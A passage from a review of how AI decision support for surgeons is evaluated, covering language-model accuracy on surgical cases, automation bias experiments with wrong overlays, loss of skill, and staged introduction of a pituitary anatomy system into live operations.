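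In *ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and DeepSeek R1 in preoperative decision-making for thyroid surgery*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared three language models with the vote of five surgeons in Guangzhou on 123 patients. DeepSeek R1 agreed with the vote on both the thyroid and the lymph nodes in 56% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 48% and Gemini Advanced in 24%. A reader would need to know how often each surgeon agreed with the vote to judge whether 56% is poor.

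Gemini's recommendations matched the surgeons' in only 7% of the cancers, mostly because it recommended different lymph node surgery, usually less extensive. The Guangzhou team consistently removed nodes near a cancer even without signs that it had spread. Surgeons in some other countries often leave these nodes in place if the cancer is small. Gemini may have recommended too little treatment or followed a different convention, and the study did not collect the patient outcomes that could help show which.

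### Language models on cardiac and spinal cases

Some researchers ask surgeons to grade a language model's whole answer, including its reasoning. In *Human and AI collaboration failures and model performance gaps in cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 15 complex scenarios written by senior heart surgeons. Each scenario had an open question, a reference answer and a weighted scoring scheme with ten dimensions. Other senior surgeons rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them.

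| Model | Median score (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| o1 | 0.896 |
| o3-mini-high | 0.854 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.792 |
| GPT-4 | 0.667 |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.521 |

Across all five models, the scores were 0.920 for understanding the scenario, 0.549 for avoiding invented facts and only 0.507 for patient safety. An answer could therefore summarise the patient's problem well and still recommend something dangerous. These scores include the weakest models, so o1's own safety score may have been higher.

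The surgeons then saw the reference answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way. On the five most heavily weighted dimensions, 10.2% became unfavourable. Leon and colleagues conclude that the surgeons had at first accepted flawed answers. This is worrying because the surgeons were experienced and had no patient waiting.

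But some surgeons may have deferred to the reference answer even where their first view was defensible. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing some raters a reference answer with a deliberate mistake. No surgeon answered the scenarios under the same conditions, so we can't tell from the 0.896 whether o1 was better or worse than a heart surgeon.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Hallucination Risk in AI Surgical Decision-Support*, tested six models on 30 spinal cases. The models gave advice based on the initial visit and again after receiving follow-up findings and scans, and three surgeons graded the answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 86.0 points, and Grok-3-Beta lowest, with 77.2. Extended reasoning did not reliably help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 80.8 with it and 81.6 without, a difference well within the stated margins.

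From the first round to the second, the score for recommendations fell by 7.4% to 81.0%, while the score for rationality rose by 2.0% to 98.1%. The researchers warn of "rational hallucinations", meaning bad advice with reasoning that sounds good. The second round had harder tasks and stricter criteria, so the fall doesn't prove that extra information made the advice worse. The gap between the two scores is still a good reason to grade advice and reasoning separately.

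### What newer models have changed

Newer models have since replaced those in both studies. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Vascular Surgery* (Wijetunga, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2025 on 42 invented cases.

| Model | Average score | Unsafe plans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| ChatGPT-5 | 86.5% | 5 of 42 (12%) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 83.5% | 10 of 42 (24%) |

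The average scores differ by less than five points, but Gemini produced over three times as many unsafe plans as Claude. A hospital that chose by average score would miss this. Unsafe plans were much more likely when a limb had suddenly lost its blood supply. These cases leave the least time to check the advice. Because there were only 42 cases, Claude's true rate of unsafe plans could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%.

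*Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management* (Dindelegan, Poupel and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on summaries of 86 real patients from a hospital in Cluj-Napoca, Romania. Its answers matched those of the hospital's specialists on 90.8% of 688 decisions. Agreement was 100% for hormone treatment, radiotherapy and targeted drugs. It was 85.8% across the four surgical decisions, and breast reconstruction had the lowest agreement of these (80.2%).

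The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the reference for those treatments came from international guidelines and the prompt asked the model to follow such guidelines. The summaries also listed any drug treatment the patient had received before surgery, even though one of the eight decisions was whether to give chemotherapy before surgery. The model still disagreed on that decision in 16% of cases. If disagreements on different decisions were independent, only about 45% of patients would have a plan that matched on all eight.

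Reconstruction depends heavily on the patient's wishes, which the summaries did not include. Dindelegan and colleagues rightly say that neither agreement nor disagreement with the surgeons proves whether the model is right.

*Comparative performance of Gemini and DeepSeek large language models* (Işık, Baklacı and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 on 121 ear operations for cholesteatoma, a skin growth that destroys bone. Gemini scored 76% for the surgical plan and DeepSeek 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. For care after surgery, Gemini scored 68% and DeepSeek 62%. The four surgeons who graded the answers had also set the reference standard, which matched the operation each patient had received. Part of the aftercare score depended on when to remove the ear packing and how long to give antibiotics, and surgeons' habits may differ on both. Every patient had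 surgery, so the study can't show whether either model would recommend an operation for someone who didn't need one.

*A comparative study of four large language models in treatment decision-making* ranks GPT-5 first for hip impingement and counts its higher stated confidence as an advantage, but high confidence helps only when the answer is right.

The newer models' scores are fairly high, but each study used its own cases and scoring scheme, so these figures don't show how much the models have improved since o1. It would help to rerun Leon and colleagues' 15 scenarios on current models and have heart surgeons answer them too.

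### Changing one fact

A model can reach the right answer by recognising a common type of case, without responding to the details of the patient's condition. Researchers can test for this by changing one fact about the patient and seeing whether the advice moves in the right direction. Unlike the tests of written reasons in the previous section, this does not check whether the model's stated reasons affected its answer.

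Suppose the original case is a healthy 40-year-old with uncomplicated appendicitis, for whom surgery and antibiotics are both reasonable.

| Change | How the advice should move |
|---|---|
| The scan also shows an appendicolith | Towards surgery |
| The patient had a heart attack two weeks ago | Towards antibiotics |
| The patient is an accountant, not a teacher | Not at all |
| The record gives the temperature in Fahrenheit | Not at all |

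The appendicolith is a particularly good test because both surgeons' opinion and the pooled trials described earlier support the expected change.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers should run each version of a case repeatedly. If the model recommends surgery in 5 of 10 runs for the original case and 9 of 10 with the appendicolith, it has probably responded correctly. The same shift in response to the patient's job would be a fault.

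Researchers already study surgeons' judgement by varying the details of a case. *The role of patient and surgeon characteristics on the treatment decision* randomly varied the X-rays and personal details in cases of broken collarbones. Surgeons rated how strongly they would recommend an operation from 0 to 100, which can show small shifts that a yes-or-no answer would hide. Researchers could test a network on the same cases. *Factors influencing UK arthroplasty surgeons' decision‐making*, on knee replacement, warns that varying every relevant fact would require far too many cases. It held the patient's preference constant, for example, so it can't show how surgeons respond to what a patient wants.

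### Script concordance and the finding that would reverse the advice

A script concordance test measures how someone revises an opinion when new information arrives. Medical schools use it to assess students. For example, a student might consider whether a patient's bowel join is leaking three days after surgery, then learn that the patient's heart rate has risen to 120. The student rates how this changes the likelihood of a leak, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely).

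A panel of experts answers the same question, and each answer gets credit according to how many experts chose it. Suppose six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0. Then +1 gets full credit, +2 gets half (3/6) and 0 gets a sixth.

This scoring usefully allows for disagreement among experts. However, it still compares the model with opinion, so a model that judged the heart rate more accurately than the panel would lose points. A model can also score higher by avoiding extreme answers if the panel rarely chooses them. When records show how often a finding occurs with and without a leak, researchers can calculate how much the probability should change and score the model against that.

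Surgeons can also ask the model which finding would reverse its advice. For example, a model that recommends removing the gallbladder today might answer that it would recommend waiting if the patient had taken a blood thinner that morning. Researchers can then add this fact to the case in a new conversation and check whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the model's description of its own behaviour was wrong. Researchers also need to check that the finding is medically sensible and that the surgeon could discover it in time. The answer "if the patient did not have gallstones" would pass the first check but would not help the surgeon.

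This question is useful in practice as well as in testing, because it gives the surgeon something specific to look for and a reason to slow down if they find it.

### Whether a network should reason like a surgeon

Some researchers want a system's advice to follow clinical reasoning, so a surgeon can check each step. The objection is that a system that only imitates surgeons can't improve on them. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose every case has two options, surgeons choose the better one 80% of the time, and the system's errors are independent of the surgeons'.

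| System | Agrees with surgeons | Chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|
| Copies surgeons' choices 95% of the time | 95% | 77% |
| Finds the better option itself 90% of the time | 74% | 90% |

A study that measured only agreement with the surgeons would rank the worse system higher. This is a serious problem for the breast and ear studies, which would count any improvement on the surgeons' decisions as an error.

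A network trained on many surgeons' decisions could still do better than most of them individually. If five surgeons are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time. The network would not correct mistakes that the surgeons share, such as confusing one bile duct with another because of a visual illusion.

Insisting that a network follow clinical reasoning can also rule out useful systems. Sturgeon classifies tumours from DNA patterns that no surgeon could interpret by eye, and hospitals can check its answers against the later laboratory diagnosis. The spinal cases also showed that orthodox reasoning does not guarantee good advice. Leivaditis and colleagues argue that human intuition is not automatically superior, and that a surgeon who keeps ignoring a well-validated system without good reason may be acting irresponsibly.

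Checkable reasoning matters most when there is no outcome to test the advice against, as with most recommendations about which operation to perform. For these recommendations, the system should show which findings its advice depends on, what evidence supports it and what would reverse it. Surgeons can check these even if the network's calculation is nothing like their own reasoning.

When the network and the surgeons disagree, researchers should give both plans to a separate panel that doesn't know which plan came from the network, then track the patients' outcomes. Following the network would change the treatment only in these cases, so this is where it could do the most good or harm.

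## Testing surgeons and the network together

A hospital can't tell how often surgeons will be right when they use a network just from how often each is right alone, because the result also depends on which advice the surgeons follow. Suppose surgeons on their own make the right decision in 80% of cases, the network gives the right advice in 90%, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

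| Surgeon's first decision | Network's advice | Cases | What the surgeon should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | Keep the decision |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Switch to the advice |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Keep the decision |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Look for another answer |

Surgeons who ignored the network would be right 800 times, and surgeons who always followed it would be right 900 times. Surgeons who resolved every disagreement with the network correctly would be right 980 times, while those who resolved every one incorrectly would be right only 720 times, even though the network and the surgeons' first decisions would be just as accurate in both cases.

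Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, causes errors in the third row, where the surgeon is right and the network is wrong. Suppose surgeons switch in 60% of the 180 cases where the advice would correct them, but also give up half of the 80 right decisions that the network contradicts. They are then right in 868 cases (720 + 108 + 40), fewer than the 900 the network gets right alone.

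Suppose the hospital has a second network that is right only 85% of the time but makes mistakes that are easier to spot, so surgeons give up only 10% of the right decisions it contradicts. They would then be right 890 times, which is more often than with the first network, even though the first network is more accurate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in general medicine in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. GPT-4 is old, but a better model would not necessarily help doctors who don't take its advice.

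Advice helps in some tasks. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez also covers, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked suspicious growths on live video, compared with 40.4% without it. Doctors can check a marked growth by looking at it, which may be why the software improved their results. If so, surgeons should find it easier to make good use of an outline of a visible artery than of advice about whether to operate.

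### Counting changes of mind

The most informative experiment records each decision twice.

1. The surgeon sees the video or record without advice, then writes down a decision and how sure they are of it.
2. The system shows its advice.
3. The surgeon records a final decision.
4. The evaluator compares both decisions with a reference standard fixed in advance.

The evaluator should report helpful changes (from wrong to right) and harmful changes (from right to wrong) separately, because an average combines them. If a wrong cut does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, two harmful changes outweigh ten helpful ones, even though the average looks like a clear gain.

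Some people will also improve just by looking again. A comparison group should therefore get a second look without any advice.

The test needs many cases with wrong advice, because a harmful change can occur only when the surgeon starts out right and the network is wrong. If a surgeon sees 20 cases, six of them with wrong advice, and the surgeon's first answer is right 80% of the time, there are about five chances for a harmful change. Twenty surgeons would provide about 96. That is enough to estimate the rate of harmful changes to within about 10 percentage points at best, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the surgeons see the same six errors. Adding surgeons would not fix this, so the evaluator also needs to include more kinds of error.

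Those errors should include things the network fails to show. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) counts failing to act because the system gave no alert as automation bias. The pituitary network, for example, missed most of the carotid in the tests described earlier. A surgeon who assumed that no artery was near because the network marked none would be making this mistake.

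Researchers have to decide how often the network's advice should be wrong in the experiment. A network with a 3% error rate would need about 200 cases to produce six errors, so researchers usually raise the rate. But surgeons who see an error in every third case will probably become suspicious, and the experiment may then understate how readily they would accept a rare error in practice.

Recording a first decision may also protect surgeons from bad advice, since they commit themselves before seeing it. An overlay already on the screen when the surgeon looks up gives no such protection. Researchers should measure the difference by randomly assigning some surgeons to see the advice from the start, and should give deliberately wrong advice only on recorded or simulated operations.

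### Wrong incision lines in gallbladder surgery

Morais, Filicori and colleagues tested how surgeons respond to wrong advice in a 2026 paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*. The surgical newsletter STITCHES summarises the paper in *The surgeon in the loop* (2026). Nineteen surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups, so the researchers controlled which were wrong. Surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of right ones. Overall, 65.4% of their responses were correct.

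If a correct response means accepting a right suggestion or rejecting a wrong one, these percentages imply 160 decisions about right suggestions.

| Suggestion | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 123 | 37 | 160 |
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |

The gap between the two acceptance rates is 16 percentage points. With so few decisions, the true gap could plausibly be from about 3 to 29 points, and the range may be wider because each surgeon made several of the decisions. If surgeons could reliably tell right suggestions from wrong ones, the gap would be close to 100 points.

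The surgeons' review made the result slightly less accurate. Accepting every suggestion would have been correct in 160 of 231 cases (69.3%), but the surgeons were correct in 65.4% because they rejected more right suggestions (37) than wrong ones (28). Their caution could still have been worthwhile, since cutting in the wrong place is worse than declining good advice. By the reasoning used earlier for thresholds, it was worthwhile if the harm of a wrong cut is at least 1.3 times the benefit of a right one (37/28).

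Suppose a system makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and surgeons respond as they did in this experiment. They would catch about 20 of the errors and accept the other 30. They would also reject about 219 good suggestions. Of the suggestions they accepted, 4% would be wrong, compared with 5% before review. Hospitals often assume that the surgeon will catch the system's mistakes, but a safety case that relies on surgeons to remove most errors would need much better evidence than this.

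The experiment can't show how surgeons would do in a real operation. Surgeons looking at a still frame can't move the camera, pull on the tissue or wait for a clearer view, which are the usual ways to resolve a doubt about anatomy. No patient's bile duct was at risk, so the surgeons may have been less careful than usual. On the other hand, they had no bleeding to deal with and nobody waiting for them to cut.

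Surgeons may have accepted some wrong lines because they would have cut there anyway, so the 60.6% acceptance rate may overstate how often the overlay misled them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a narrower measure, how often wrong advice overturned a previously correct judgement. This happened in 7% of cases in an online experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images with and without AI. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a similar figure, 6%, from an older study of a computerised diagnostic system. These figures are much lower than 60.6% partly because they leave out everyone who was wrong to begin with, so they don't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than surgeons do.

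### The pituitary system on still images

The London group that built the pituitary anatomy system has tested it with clinicians several times. In the earliest study, *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (2024), Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues asked 24 people to outline the sella on six images, then laid the network's outline over each drawing and let the person change it. The table shows the Dice scores for the least experienced group, the most experienced group and everyone together.

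| Group | Alone | With the network | Images that improved | Images that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% | 24 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Experts | 73.4% | 74.5% | 13 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| All 24 participants | 70.7% | 77.5% | 73 of 144 | 27 of 144 |

The average gain was about 7 points, but results got worse on nearly one image in five. Experts made one harmful change for about every two helpful ones. These counts are approximate because the paper lists only 76 changed outlines but 100 changed scores.

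The danger of an error in an outline depends on its location. The sella is the safe place to enter, so an outline that extends past its edge could lead a surgeon to open the bone over a carotid artery. Errors of this kind fell from 24.6% to 19.8% overall, but only from 24.0% to 23.2% among experts.

Some of the improvement may not have come from better knowledge of anatomy. Everyone saw the images a second time, and no group looked again without the network. The same team also drew both the outlines used to train the network and the reference outlines, using the same method. Participants who copied the network's edge would have picked up the team's drawing habits, which would also have raised their scores. The team chose clear frames with little blood, and all participants came from one hospital.

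### Simulated operations with an overlay

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* describes the group's later test of surgeons operating on physical models. Nineteen neurosurgeons each removed a simulated tumour once with the overlay and once without it, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Their average technical score was 19.8 with the overlay and 17.3 without it. The rise in workload mentioned earlier was measured during the same operations.

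The paper concludes that trainees benefited while experts' performance stayed high and stable, which may be true, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The 15 trainees improved by 2.6 points, from 16.6 to 19.2. The averages for the whole group imply that the four experts improved nearly as much, from about 20 to 22. With only four experts, the trial could not show whether experts benefit less.

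A higher technical score is closer to what patients need than a better outline on a still image. But the trial tested whether the overlay helps in general, and the team left over-reliance for later work. A surgeon could operate better on average with the overlay and still injure an artery by following it when it was wrong. Repeating the trial on a plastic model with a few deliberately misplaced outlines would test for this without harming anyone.

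### Confidence labels and background on the model

The randomised trial *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* did include poor advice. It assigned 70 clinicians to either a basic display, which showed only the network's outline, or an enhanced one, which added labels indicating how reliable each outline was, an explanation of the model and its earlier publications. Participants outlined the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the option of using the network, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Thirty-one in the basic group and 33 in the enhanced group finished.

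| Measure | Basic | Enhanced | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trust when the network was at its best | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.521 |
| Median trust when it was at its worst | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.035 |
| Median trust on the final clip | 4.33 | 3.67 | 0.019 |
| Spread of scores when the network was inaccurate | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.004 |

Trust fell by 2 points between the best and worst clips in the enhanced group and by 1.33 in the basic group, so the additions seem to have made people more responsive to the network's quality. The result is encouraging but not strong, because the trial compared trust on several clips, which makes a P value of 0.035 more likely to occur by chance.

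The researchers showed the clips in order of declining network accuracy, except for the last one, where the network presumably did better again. Trust recovered by about the same amount in both groups and remained lower in the enhanced group. That lower trust might have been sensible, or it might have been leftover suspicion of advice that was now good. Trust ratings can't show which, so researchers would have to check whether these clinicians turned down a better outline.

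Performance did not differ significantly between the groups on either the best or the worst clip. The most interesting result is that the middle half of the enhanced group's Dice scores fell within a band of 0.07, a third as wide as the basic group's. This could mean fewer people drew dangerously bad outlines, but the spread would also narrow if the best scores dropped. The share of clinicians whose outline crossed into an artery would be a more useful measure.

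The trial can't isolate the effect of the confidence labels, because the enhanced group received the labels and the background reading together. Reading about the model's past failures might have been enough to make people cautious, in which case the hospital could leave the labels off and keep the screen clear. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: outline alone, outline with labels, outline with background, and outline with both. Dividing 64 people this way would leave only 16 per group, so the trial would need to be several times larger.

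### How far experience protects

The clearest figures on experience come from radiology. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez discusses, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
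| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more than half the time. Some of the drop in accuracy may reflect harder images rather than misleading advice, and measuring how much would require unaided readings of the same mammograms. The exact percentages don't transfer to surgery, because the radiologists were assigning still images to one of several standard categories.

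In Aubreville's experiment, pathologists with more experience or more faith in their own ability relied less on the AI. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A surgeon's confidence in an AI-assisted decision is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it.

Under time pressure, the pathologists' estimates moved further towards the AI's figure and their accuracy seemed to suffer more, although wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often. For example, a pathologist who would have said 40% might settle on 45% after seeing the AI's 60%, or on 50% if rushed. Counting overturned judgements would miss this shift. For decisions about quantities, such as how much tissue to remove, evaluators should therefore record how far the surgeon moved as well as whether the final answer was acceptable.

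An overlay might also hinder experts even when it is correct. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of bowel operations in which injuries had occurred, with or without overlays from a system called EUREKA. For one of the videos, recognition of the injury was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, with an interval from −7.4 to 20.8, so the overlay might have helped considerably or done slight harm. Surgeons without Japan's certificate of skill in keyhole surgery did better with the overlay, but among certified surgeons, 70.4% recognised the injury with it and 84.6% without it. That difference could be due to chance, and the paper describes as speculative its explanation that overlays may disturb experts' visual search habits.

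The overlay did not lead surgeons to report more injuries that weren't there. The paper sensibly does not treat this as proof of safety, because in a real operation surgeons are often right to suspect an injury, look closely and find nothing.

These findings suggest that a hospital should test a system on both senior surgeons and trainees, because results from one group may not hold for the other. Trainees probably gain the most from good advice and lose the most from bad advice. Experts gain less and are harder to mislead, though the heart surgeons who initially approved flawed answers from language models show that it can still happen.

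### Remedies and their evidence

A surgeon could point to the planned cut before turning on the overlay. This takes a few seconds and makes any disagreement obvious. It is also the easiest remedy to build into software, which could hold back its answer until the user enters one. But Aubreville's pathologists had also made their own estimates, and they still abandoned some correct ones after seeing wrong advice. None of the surgical experiments above compared deciding first with seeing the advice at once, so the size of any benefit in surgery is unknown. Deciding first would also be impractical during a haemorrhage.

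Khan and colleagues report that in the pituitary system's first live operations, the overlay stayed off until someone pressed a foot pedal. This limits distraction and leaves the surgeon a clear view of the tissue, but there is little reason to think it prevents automation bias once the overlay is on. In a trial of 44 physicians described by the newsletter AI-Rx, wrong suggestions from ChatGPT misled participants even though they could choose whether to consult it and could reject its advice.

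Letting surgeons choose when to see the network's advice can raise the error rate of the advice they see. They are most likely to press the pedal that turns on the overlay when blood or scarring hides the anatomy, which is also when the network is most likely to be wrong. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy at the moments when surgeons turn the overlay on, because an average over the whole operation could be much too favourable.

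**Confidence labels** have the most direct surgical evidence, from the pituitary trial, although that trial tested them only together with background reading. Surgeons also liked them best of the displays in the survey by Khan and colleagues. A 60% label on a wrong outline encourages surgeons to check it again, but a 95% label could make them more likely to accept the outline than if it had no label. An experiment should include errors labelled with high confidence and report them separately, since labels can't help with those and may do harm.

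The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to spot their errors. Each then worked through six cases. Half of the physicians received suggestions without errors, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias. The trial shows that training did not eliminate the bias, but without an untrained group for comparison, it can't rule out that training reduced it considerably.

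General lessons about AI may also be less useful than practice with a particular system's mistakes. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* lists possible remedies that include teaching users when a system is reliable and reminding them that they are accountable. For the pituitary network, such training could show surgeons frames in which the network missed the carotid. Velicki and colleagues recommend simulations with incorrect prompts, corrupted data, lost navigation and disagreement between the algorithm and what the surgeon finds. These are good ideas that still need testing. A fair test would use errors that the surgeons had not seen in training, and would be repeated some months later to check whether they still remembered what they had learned.

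The experiments with wrong advice described earlier gave little support for heatmaps, and written explanations carry a similar risk. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomised 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Experienced surgeons might resist misleading explanations better than the students did.

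Until there is better evidence, the safest approach is to have the system abstain when its confidence is low, so that fewer wrong suggestions reach the surgeon, and to require an independent check before any step that can't be undone. For drilling near the carotid, that check could be the ultrasound probe, which doesn't depend on the surgeon noticing that the outline looks odd. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of keyhole and endoscopic surgeons, argues that adding AI changes the human part of the risk without removing it.

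### Whether surgeons lose skill

If surgeons come to depend on an overlay, they may do worse without it than they did before they had it. The best-known evidence is from a colonoscopy study published in 2025. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations before their centres began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth, according to Sánchez. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was partly to blame.

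The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other explanations are possible. Patients in the later period might have had fewer adenomas, or doctors might have used AI for the patients most likely to have them and examined the rest unaided. Sánchez describes the finding as a signal that needs confirmation, which seems right.

There is even less evidence from surgery. Velicki and colleagues write that nobody has yet established that AI causes a loss of manual skill in heart surgery, though they consider it a plausible hazard. They are particularly concerned that trainees who receive continuous prompts can complete an operation without learning the anatomy or what to do when the plan fails. In the 2024 pituitary study, students with the network scored higher than experts without it (78.9% against 73.4%). This result shows how useful the overlay was while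 it was on, but not what the students could do once it was off.

Hospitals can test for this, but they have to start before introducing the system, while they can still measure how well surgeons do without having used it. Each surgeon should first complete a set of recorded or simulated cases unaided, then repeat the exercise about every six months with new cases of similar difficulty. If some surgeons start using the system a year later than others, the later group's results during that year will show how much scores change for unrelated reasons.

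Simulated cases are better than patient outcomes for detecting a loss of skill, because outcomes would take too long. Even for adenoma detection, a common event, a centre would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 28.4% to 22.4%. Serious surgical injuries are far rarer, so detecting a loss of skill from them would take much longer.

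## Moving into live operations under regulation and monitoring

A system that works in simulation can still fail in the operating theatre, sometimes for reasons unrelated to anatomy. When surgeons in London first tried the pituitary system in live operations, it failed to start in two of eight because of a computer boot fault. A hospital should therefore introduce a system in stages and give it more influence only after the previous stage has gone well.

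| Stage | How the hospital uses the system | What this can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | It processes live cases, but the surgical team can't see the output | Accuracy, calibration, delays and breakdowns on the hospital's own equipment | How surgeons respond to it |
| First use | The team can see the output and is free to ignore it | Whether it fits into an operation, and any obvious hazards | Benefit, and all but the most common harms |
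| Small study | Several surgeons use it in perhaps 20–50 operations | Usability, typical errors and how use changes with practice | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients have an operation with the system | The effect on patients' outcomes | Rare harms, and the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring | Surgeons use it routinely | Drift, rare failures and loss of skill | Often, the cause of a change |

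### Silent running

Silent running is the best time to test calibration, because surgeons can't act on warnings they don't see. It also tests the system on the hospital's own cameras and patients. Cosma and colleagues describe a gallbladder system called SurgFlow that ran this way in three operations, receiving a second copy of the video while the surgeon saw none of its output. Three operations can show that a system runs, but they are too few to measure how often it fails. A hospital would need to run the system silently in 149 operations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 2% of operations.

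Cosma and colleagues warn against counting silent tests together with studies in which surgeons saw the output, because this makes the technology look more mature than it is. Even the studies with a live display were small. Two Japanese studies showed overlays during 10 and 20 gallbladder operations, and another group tested a network that assesses the critical view of safety in 40. Studies across the field were inconsistent in reporting delays, downtime, overrides and what teams did when the system failed.

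A hospital should also decide in advance whether anyone will watch the silent output during the operation. An observer who sees the network mark an artery under the surgeon's drill would feel obliged to speak up, which would end the silent test for that patient. It is simpler to store the output and review it afterwards.

### The pituitary operation in London

In May 2026, the neurosurgeon Hani Marcus and his team at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, a 48-year-old man at risk of going blind. University College London Hospitals, the group that includes the hospital, announced the operation in August as a world first. In *World-first*, Iraola Iribarren (2026) describes the surgery as "guided live by artificial intelligence", with software that highlighted critical structures at the base of the brain.

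The surgical team's paper gives a more modest account. The first of the eight patients whom Khan and colleagues describe was a 48-year-old man with a pituitary tumour at least 10 mm across, so he is very probably Hibbert. If so, the network outlined only the sella, not the carotid arteries or the optic nerves, and part of its outline wrongly covered a carotid. The patient came to no harm, but a surgeon who had treated that outline as a safe area to drill could have injured the artery.

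The surgeons stayed in control throughout. The main screen showed the normal picture, and a second monitor showed the pedal-operated overlay and confidence score. The team used the overlay only to get their bearings just before opening the bone and the membrane beneath it, when they also routinely use other navigation tools. Khan and colleagues describe the system at this stage as a training and educational tool rather than a primary decision-support system, so saying it "guided" the operations would overstate its role.

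The operation seems to have belonged to the trial registered as NCT07568366, since Khan and colleagues give that registration number for their series. A copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026) lists a start date of 1 June, which suggests a separate, later study, but that date was an estimate, last updated on 5 May. An earlier version of their paper from June, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, already covered six patients. According to the registry entry, the output would appear on tablets for trainees and nurses rather than for the lead surgeon. In the published series, surgeons could call it up themselves, so a wrong outline could reach the person holding the drill more directly.

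Hibbert's operation shows that the software could run in a working theatre without disrupting surgery. As the patient charity brainstrust points out, it can't show that AI saved his sight. Removing a tumour that presses on the optic nerves often improves vision without any AI. It also isn't clear that the overlay changed what the surgeons did. Khan and colleagues concentrated on the network's errors and paid less attention to cases where it might have improved a decision.

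### What six operations add

The system worked in six of the eight operations, and none of those six patients had a complication that the team attributed to AI. However, six operations are too few to rule out a true rate of such complications as high as 39%.

Reviewers scored the surgeons' technique from video without knowing which operations had used AI. The average was 27.2 out of 30 with the system, compared with 28.6 in the team's earlier operations. Khan and colleagues do not consider this a meaningful decline. The two operations where the system failed to start averaged 27.0, so difficult cases or chance could explain the lower scores at least as well as the overlay. Two of the six patients had already had pituitary surgery, which distorts the anatomy.

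The team revised the network between operations, using four versions in six operations. It added carotid outlines in the fourth case, but there the network marked only the centre of the bulge that the artery makes in the bone. In the sixth, the outlines of the sella and carotids were only partly correct. By the eighth, the sella outline was accurate and the carotid outline had improved. Instruments in front of the camera could still distort the overlay.

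Fixing errors between operations is the purpose of such an early study, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Before the first operation, the team retrained the network on all 110 patients in its collection, including the 13 whose videos it had held back for testing. The accuracy figures from that test therefore describe an earlier version of the network than any used on patients. Testing every new version on a fixed set of videos kept out of training would show whether correcting one error had introduced another.

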